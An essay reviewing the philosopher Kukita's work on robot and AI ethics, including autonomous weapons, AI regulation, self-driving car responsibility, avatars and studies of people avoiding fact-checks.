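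Kusano accepts this for the robots of 2017 but not for later ones. A toy captivates people only in a limited setting, but a robot that looks just like a person could do so anywhere, and the company behind it would have data on which behaviour moves people most. Kusano would consider banning the collection of people's emotional data, or requiring robots to look like robots. This is a good objection, and chatbots have made it more pressing, since they can hold someone's attention for hours without a human face.

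Kukita had raised a similar worry before the review appeared. "Wheat and Pepper", an essay from September 2017 that Morioka's volume reprints in English, is about how people and technologies shape each other. Pepper is a robot that SoftBank advertised as understanding emotions. The wheat refers to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that early farmers ate worse, worked harder and caught more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Farming spread anyway because it fed more people per acre, and once the population had grown, people could not return to hunting and gathering.

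Kukita explains this with Richard Dawkins's idea of memes, units of culture that people copy and that spread or die out somewhat as genes do. A useful technology usually spreads because it benefits people, but some technologies spread by exploiting a weakness. Heroin exploits the body's chemistry, and social robots could exploit people's readiness to see friends and enemies everywhere, which Kukita calls a "security hole" in human psychology. In one experiment, babies watched a round shape trying to climb a slope while a triangle helped and a square got in the way, and afterwards they seemed to prefer the triangle. When Boston Dynamics released a video of someone kicking its four-legged robot Spot, some viewers thought the kick was unethical.

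The essay contrasts Turkle, who fears that people will lose the habit of talking face to face, with the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Andy Clark, who are more hopeful. Kukita had translated Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs* with Makoto Kureha and Kanae Nishio in 2015. Clark expects people to adapt to the new tools as they did to the old. Kukita suspects that Clark and Floridi are partly easing the pain of a change that companies and governments will push through anyway, and replies that nobody can predict how social robots will change what people expect of each other.

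The comparison with wheat helps distinguish how far a technology spreads from how much good it does, but it is less helpful for prediction. Penicillin and heroin both spread, and only their effects on the people who took them showed which was the parasite. Kukita's evidence on social media has the same limits. A long study of Facebook users linked heavier use to lower well-being, but a survey that found American students less empathetic than their predecessors did not establish why.

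### Autonomous weapons

The debate over robot weapons is Kukita's clearest case of moral software serving as a licence to use machines. In Okamoto's summary, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots would be less likely than human soldiers to commit war crimes or fire by mistake, so armies should develop and use them. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. Arkin designed an "ethical governor" that checks each attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. He also included a kind of guilt, which builds up after unexpected harm until the robot can no longer use its weapons.

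Kukita's early objection was about responsibility. The 2015 conference paper cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, because the programmers didn't intend it, the commander didn't choose it and punishing a machine makes no sense. Arkin's design partly addresses this by also making an operator accept responsibility before a mission. At the 2015 workshop, Kojiro Honda presented a draft charter of robot ethics by a group that was probably the one Kukita helped to run. Like Arkin's design, the charter would have people settle who is responsible beforehand, in its case before using any robot whose actions could have morally important consequences. But it also rules out developing robots whose purpose is to harm people, which Arkin could not accept.

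Kukita takes a different position in the textbook. According to Kusano's review, chapter 7 finds no reason to think that using autonomous weapons is especially bad compared with using other weapons. It still concludes that states must restrict or ban them, because of the arms race and because they change what acts of war mean.

I think this is a better argument, because Kukita can accept everything Arkin says about how robots behave in battle. Arkin compares a robot with a soldier in the same war. If robots halved the number of crimes in each war but made wars three times as common, the total number of crimes would rise by half. Arkin would have to show that the weapons don't make war more likely, and he can't do that by showing that robots behave well in battle.

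Kukita sets out the logic of the arms race in "Wheat and Pepper". People evolved in small groups and sympathise more easily with their own side, so they expect outsiders to betray them and think it rational to prepare. Each country then builds weapons to keep the peace. Everyone would be safer without them, but no country wants to give them up first. Kukita also mentions the AK-47 rifle, which differed from its rivals mainly in having looser tolerances between its parts. That made it reliable and easy to produce, and it ended up with terrorists and criminals all over the world.

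This argument has two weaknesses. It applies to any effective weapon, so it doesn't explain why autonomous ones need a separate ban. It also suggests that a ban would be very hard to get. States have agreed to ban chemical weapons, but inspectors can look for stocks of nerve gas. Autonomy is largely a matter of software, which an army could install after the inspectors had left.

The case against these weapons may therefore have to rest more on the point about the meaning of war, to which Kukita has kept returning. After a 2014 conference paper, "Another Case against Killer Robots", they wrote about the logic and ethics of remote war in 2018. In an October 2019 essay in the monthly magazine *Sekai*, Kukita called robot weapons a technology for automating killing, and in 2022 they contributed a chapter on autonomous weapons and the transformation of war to *軍事研究を哲学する* ("Philosophising about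 Military Research"). A common form of this argument is that soldiers who kill at no risk to themselves are no longer fighting in the traditional sense, and that voters have less reason to oppose a war in which none of their own people die. A defender of the weapons can answer that cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones have already removed most of the risk for the side that has them. But autonomous weapons also remove the need for anyone to decide on each killing, which again raises the question of responsibility that the textbook had seemed to set aside.

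### Risk analysis and ethics

Kukita's work on regulation grew alongside these debates. In February 2020, Kukita and four others edited *人工知能と人間・社会* ("Artificial Intelligence, People and Society"). That December, Kukita was part of a team of six, led by Kiyotaka Naoe, that published a Japanese translation of Mark Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics*. Its final chapters cover policy proposals, the difficulties policymakers face, and the climate.

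In 2022 Kukita examined the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI law. The Commission sorted AI systems by whether their risk was unacceptable, high, or low to minimal, and proposed different rules for each level. In an abstract on Nagoya University's profile, Kukita argues that risk analysts work with criteria fixed in advance, whereas ethics has to include questioning and changing the criteria. Kukita concludes that governments need both risk analysis and ethics.

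A city might want cameras that recognise faces in the street. A risk analyst can measure how often the system mistakes one person for another, and whether it does so more often for some groups. A system that made no errors would pass this assessment, but it could also follow everyone in the city. Whether people should have to live like that is a question about which criteria to use.

Regulators could reply that they do revise their rules. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added some before the law took effect in 2024. The law also lets the Commission extend the list of high-risk uses, but only to uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights to a similar degree. The list can therefore change more easily than the standard behind it, which supports Kukita's distinction. But a company needs to know whether it can sell its product,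 and it can't find out from an inquiry that may reopen any criterion at any time. Kukita's answer, that the two methods complement each other, leaves open who should decide when to stop asking.

"Agile governance", which Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has promoted since about 2020, is one attempt at an answer. Governments, companies and citizens set goals instead of fixing detailed rules in advance. They then try out ways of meeting the goals, check the results and revise their methods. They also revise the goals when circumstances change. Kukita reviewed the subject for roboticists in *Agile Governance and Robot/AI Ethics* (2025). The approach appeals to anyone who wants ethics to question the criteria, since it at least sets a time for doing so. But people may not use that time to question the goals, because it is much easier to check whether a robot has met its safety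 target than to judge whether the target was the right one.

In May 2024 Kukita spoke at the Philosophical Association of Japan's symposium on AI and the future of humanity. The resulting paper, "Two Cultures in the Twenty-First Century", appeared in April 2025. Its title recalls C. P. Snow's 1959 lecture on the gulf between scientists and literary intellectuals. Kukita has spent much of their career in both cultures, and by then was also working with the roboticist Takayuki Kanda on "moral computing" for avatars, despite having criticized functional morality.

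## Surveys and experiments with collaborators

Kukita has also worked on surveys and experiments, usually in teams led by others. Most of these studies are about what people would accept from machines or whom they would blame when something goes wrong, which philosophers who argue about moral machines often have to guess.

### How much would people leave to machines by 2025?

In December 2015 and February 2016, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and colleagues asked people in Japan how far they would leave eight activities to machines over the next ten years. The activities were driving, childcare, elderly care, life choices such as jobs and marriage, health, creative work, disaster response and military operations. Kukita is eighth of the twelve authors on two journal articles about the survey, so others probably did most of the work.

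The researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence". In *Relationships between humans and machines* (2016), Ema explains that earlier surveys had mostly defined it as a machine at least as intelligent as a person. Nobody had built one, so those surveys ended up asking about a distant future in which machines replaced people. Ema's group asked instead about "intelligent machines and systems" that work out what someone wants or needs and act on it in advance, such as self-driving cars and phone apps that help with decisions. For each activity, respondents chose one of five answers:

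1. People do it alone.
2. People take the lead and use machines.
3. Machines do it while people monitor them.
4. Machines do it almost entirely.
5. Don't know.

The first round covered six groups.

| Group | People | Men | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on intelligent machines | 110 | 88% | 90% |
| Humanities and social science researchers | 112 | 77% | 82% |
| Policymakers and research funders | 79 | 86% | 82% |
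| Science fiction writers, editors and other creative workers | 45 | 78% | 24% |
| Other scientists, engineers and doctors | 455 | 91% | 93% |
| General public | 500 | 50% | 6% |

The second round added 500 people from private AI research, law, government and think tanks, the media and religion.

Members of the public were the most cautious, choosing "people alone" more often than the other groups for every activity. Driving divided respondents most. About 10% of the public would leave it almost entirely to machines, compared with about 40% of AI researchers and creative workers.

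Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016), in *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention*, concluded that respondents were more positive about machines where society has to agree on their use, as with driving, disasters and defence, and wanted humans in charge of personal decisions. The answers also fit a simpler explanation. Driving, disaster response and war are dangerous, and it is fairly easy to tell when a machine has done them badly, whereas there is no agreed way to judge a choice of spouse.

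The respondents' reasons also make the results harder to interpret. Some chose an answer because it seemed "more realistic", and others because they thought people ought to do the job themselves, so an average of their answers mixes forecasts with moral views. The average can also hide disagreement, because a group split evenly between the first and fourth answers scores 2.5, the same as a group split evenly between the second and third.

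Ema's group recruited volunteer specialists for the first round through mailing lists, Facebook groups and leaflets, while a survey company found the members of the public and everyone in the second round. Only 45 creative workers took part, so 40% of them is about 18 people. In *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) call the survey preliminary and say they plan another.

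The ten years have now passed. Waymo has sold driverless rides in San Francisco since August 2023, according to a March 2026 talk by Ayako Taniguchi, a University of Tsukuba professor who studies how people respond to new forms of transport. Respondents in 2015 and 2016 tended to want creative work left to people, but by 2025 millions were using AI to make pictures and write text.

Kukita, Ema and others later built AIR-VAS, a 2021 prototype of a tool to help people notice such differences in values. It draws a network of the words that people use together in a group discussion, picks out opinions characteristic of one group and shows them to the others. According to the abstract on Nagoya University's profile, the team hoped that seeing other viewpoints would also give people new ideas.

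### Self-driving cars and the wish to punish

Kukita's work with Taniguchi began with public acceptance of technology. KAKEN lists two 2020 papers by a team that included them both, comparing Japan, Britain and Germany. One is about the tone of public debate on automated vehicles, and the other is about "not in my back yard" attitudes, where people favour a technology in general but don't want it near their homes. In a 2020 presentation with Kukita and Taniguchi, Torsten Fleischer and two other researchers from Karlsruhe listed what promoters of self-driving cars promise: safer roads, more efficient transport, free time on the journey, and mobility for people the present system excludes. The cars can only provide these benefits if people are willing to use them.

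In 2023 Kukita, Shinya Hayashi and Taniguchi surveyed people about two problems that arise when a self-driving car crashes. One is the retribution gap, in which people want someone punished for harm done by a machine but nobody is a fitting target. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving cars, apparently in revenge.

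The other problem is moral luck. People often judge someone by results that the person could not control. Suppose two owners let the same software drive them home on the same wet evening, and each looks at a phone for five seconds. A child runs in front of one car and is killed, while nobody runs in front of the other. Most people would blame the first car's owner far more, even though both owners behaved identically. This conflicts with the common principle that people are to blame only for what they control.

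A passenger in a self-driving car may not control enough to deserve any blame. An essay from the Prindle Institute compares the passenger to an adult who shares the reins with someone else. The adult is only partly in control but still responsible for a risky activity, so bad luck can make the adult more blameworthy. The essay concedes that the comparison works less well as the software improves. Accidents happen quickly, and a passenger who grabs the wheel may make things worse.

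KAKEN lists Kukita as the survey paper's first author but gives no findings. Hayashi was the first-named speaker when the three presented the subject at the Society for Philosophy and Technology's Tokyo conference in June 2023. The conference theme was technology and mobility, according to PhilEvents' *23th SPT Biennial Conference*.

In an earlier Japanese study, *Responsibility judgments toward traffic accidents by autonomous cars* (2017), Tetsushi Tanibe and Kaori Karasawa gave people a description of a fictitious crash. Participants did not accept that the AI was responsible, even when it behaved as if it had a mind of its own. If people generally think this way, they may blame an owner or manufacturer who has done nothing wrong. They would also find it hard to follow Kukita's 2017 advice to stop asking who is to blame. But the participants had lost nothing in the crash they read about,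 and victims' families may react differently.

Real crashes can also involve companies that behave badly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise withdrew from the business in December 2024, according to Taniguchi. Cruise was unlucky in the first collision, but regulators also accused it of withholding video of what happened next. Punishing a company may satisfy many people, in which case the retribution gap would be smaller than it looks.

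### Avatars and moral computing

A cybernetic avatar is a robot or on-screen figure through which someone acts at a distance. Because a person operates it, it seems at first to avoid the retribution gap. Hiroshi Ishiguro, an Osaka University roboticist known for building androids that look like real people, leads a large Japanese project to develop these avatars. In 2022 Kukita, Ishiguro, Takayuki Kanda and two others organised a workshop on the project's ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). According to the abstract on Nagoya University's profile of Kukita, the organisers wanted everyone to be able to take part in activities as they wish, without being limited by physical constraints, and thought that technology alone could not achieve this.

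In 2021 Kukita, Masahiko Inami and others introduced a special journal issue on augmenting the human body. They contrasted automation with what they call "JIZAI", technology that people use as freely as their own hands and feet. One of their examples is "shadow cloning", in which a person acts through more than one body. Someone acting through five avatars can't attend to all of them at once, so software has to generate some of their speech, and it is again unclear who is responsible for what it says.

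Kanda and Kukita's 2022 paper, on which Kukita was the corresponding author, discusses "moral computing" for avatars and its ethical challenges. Earlier, in 2015, Dražen Brščić, Kanda and two colleagues had reported that children blocked, insulted and sometimes kicked a robot in a shopping mall. They reduced the abuse by programming the robot to predict it and move away in time.

An avatar needs software that can deal with misconduct by its operator and by the people it interacts with. Suppose someone at home serves customers in a shop through a robot. If a customer becomes abusive, the software could warn the customer or alert the operator. It could also block the operator's insults before the robot speaks them.

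To do this, the software would have to monitor everyone nearby, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It would also need a standard of rudeness, but friends can joke in words that would be insulting from a stranger. And if it quietly removed the operator's insults, customers would no longer know how the operator was treating them. This is close to Kukita's 2015 worry about authenticity. An alert to the operator is easier to defend, because a person still decides what to do and can take responsibility for it. Kukita was still speaking about the technical and ethical problems of moral computing in March 2025.

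In July 2024 Fuki Ueno, Kukita and four others presented a comparison of robot avatars and video calls in hybrid meetings, where some people are in the room and others join remotely. Kukita was the last author. The team was interested in social presence, the sense that a distant person is really there. A robot gives that person a physical body in the room, but a video call shows their face. Greater presence wouldn't necessarily make a meeting better, and people may pay attention to a robot partly because it is new. Researchers would have to follow the same group over many meetings to find out.

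In March 2025 Kukita, Shun Tsugita, Yurina Someya and Ueno presented a survey of ethical attitudes to avatars in Japan, the United States and Spain. An earlier talk on Nagoya University's list covered only Japan and the United States. Differences between countries in such a survey may reflect attitudes to AI in general rather than to avatars. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* discusses interviews by the polling company Ipsos with over 23,000 adults in 32 countries, and describes Japanese opinion on AI as strikingly pessimistic.

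They may also confuse the two. In Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family*, an August 2026 report on a Japanese poll, 24.9% of respondents thought that more advanced AI would replace their friends and families, and 65.1% did not. The share was about 30% in every age group up to the fifties, so older people must have lowered the average. Someone who fears being left with machines for company might reject an avatar, even though a distant grandchild could use it to visit.

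### Fact-checks that people avoid

Kukita's experiments with Yuko Tanaka are about misinformation, the subject of the post-truth grant. In a 2023 study, Tanaka, Kukita and four others asked 506 people which news stories about COVID-19 they believed, then recorded whether participants clicked on links to fact-checks of the false ones. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the data. According to the abstract on Nagoya University's profile, 43% of participants selectively avoided fact-checks of false news that they believed, and kept 93% of their false beliefs.

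The team compared people's clicks with a mathematical baseline, because anyone who opens only a few links will miss some by chance. As a simplified example, suppose four of ten links contradict something a person believes. Someone who opens five at random will open two of those four on average and has only about a 2% chance of missing all four, so a person who misses all four is probably avoiding them.

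One psychological trait, reflexiveness, predicted who would avoid the facts. Designers may be able to use this to decide whom to help, but it doesn't show that the trait causes the avoidance. The stories were all about COVID-19, on which many people had strong views, and avoidance may be less common on other subjects. Avoidance is still a problem for fact-checkers, because they can't persuade people who don't open their articles.

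A second 2023 paper, "Fight Bias with Bias?", tests two interventions to reduce this avoidance. In "Beyond Click to Cognition", from April 2025, the team presents interventions that it calls effective at getting people to examine their false beliefs. This is a better aim than getting people to open a fact-check, which they can do without thinking about it. It is also easier to defend, because it leaves people free to decide that the fact-checker is wrong. Using one bias to overcome another exploits a weakness, much as Kukita feared social robots would. Kukita was the fifth of seven authors on the 2025 paper, and Tanaka was the first.

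### Can a survey show what is right?

In *Ethics as Social Acceptance* (2022), which discusses technologies such as self-driving cars and AI diagnosis, Norihisa Miki of Keio University holds that ethics is social acceptance. This is convenient for engineers, who can measure acceptance. But it means that the majority can never be wrong, and that anyone who objects to a widely accepted practice is mistaken by definition until enough people agree with them.

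In a paper on the social acceptance of self-driving cars, Hideaki Sato avoids this problem by distinguishing what people accept from what would be acceptable after reflection. Sato also cites Kukita's longtime collaborator Nobutsugu Kanzaki, who warns that the vagueness of "social acceptance" can hinder work between disciplines. An ordinary survey measures only what people accept now. Researchers can get closer to reflective judgements by giving respondents good information and time to discuss it, but a group can reflect carefully and still reach an unjust conclusion.

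It can be hard even to say what people accept now. In a January 2026 paper, Tanibe reports an online survey of 221 people about what they expect of AI when norms conflict. One of Tanibe's examples is a road where nearly everyone drives faster than the posted limit. A self-driving car could obey the limit or keep up with the traffic. The drivers clearly accept speeding in practice, but many would probably also say the limit is right.

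Surveys are more useful for testing the factual claims in moral arguments. The retribution gap, for example, would largely disappear if people did not want anyone punished after a crash that was nobody's fault. A survey showing that they did want punishment would still leave open whether they should get it. Ema's survey was similarly useful because it showed that AI researchers were a poor guide to what the public wanted from self-driving cars.

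Taniguchi's 2026 talk included a survey of San Francisco area residents, who, unlike Ema's respondents ten years earlier, could see driverless taxis on their streets. They can say whether the taxis frighten them or make it easier to get home at night. But even if most are happy with the taxis, that doesn't settle whether it is fair to put a pedestrian at risk for the passengers' convenience.
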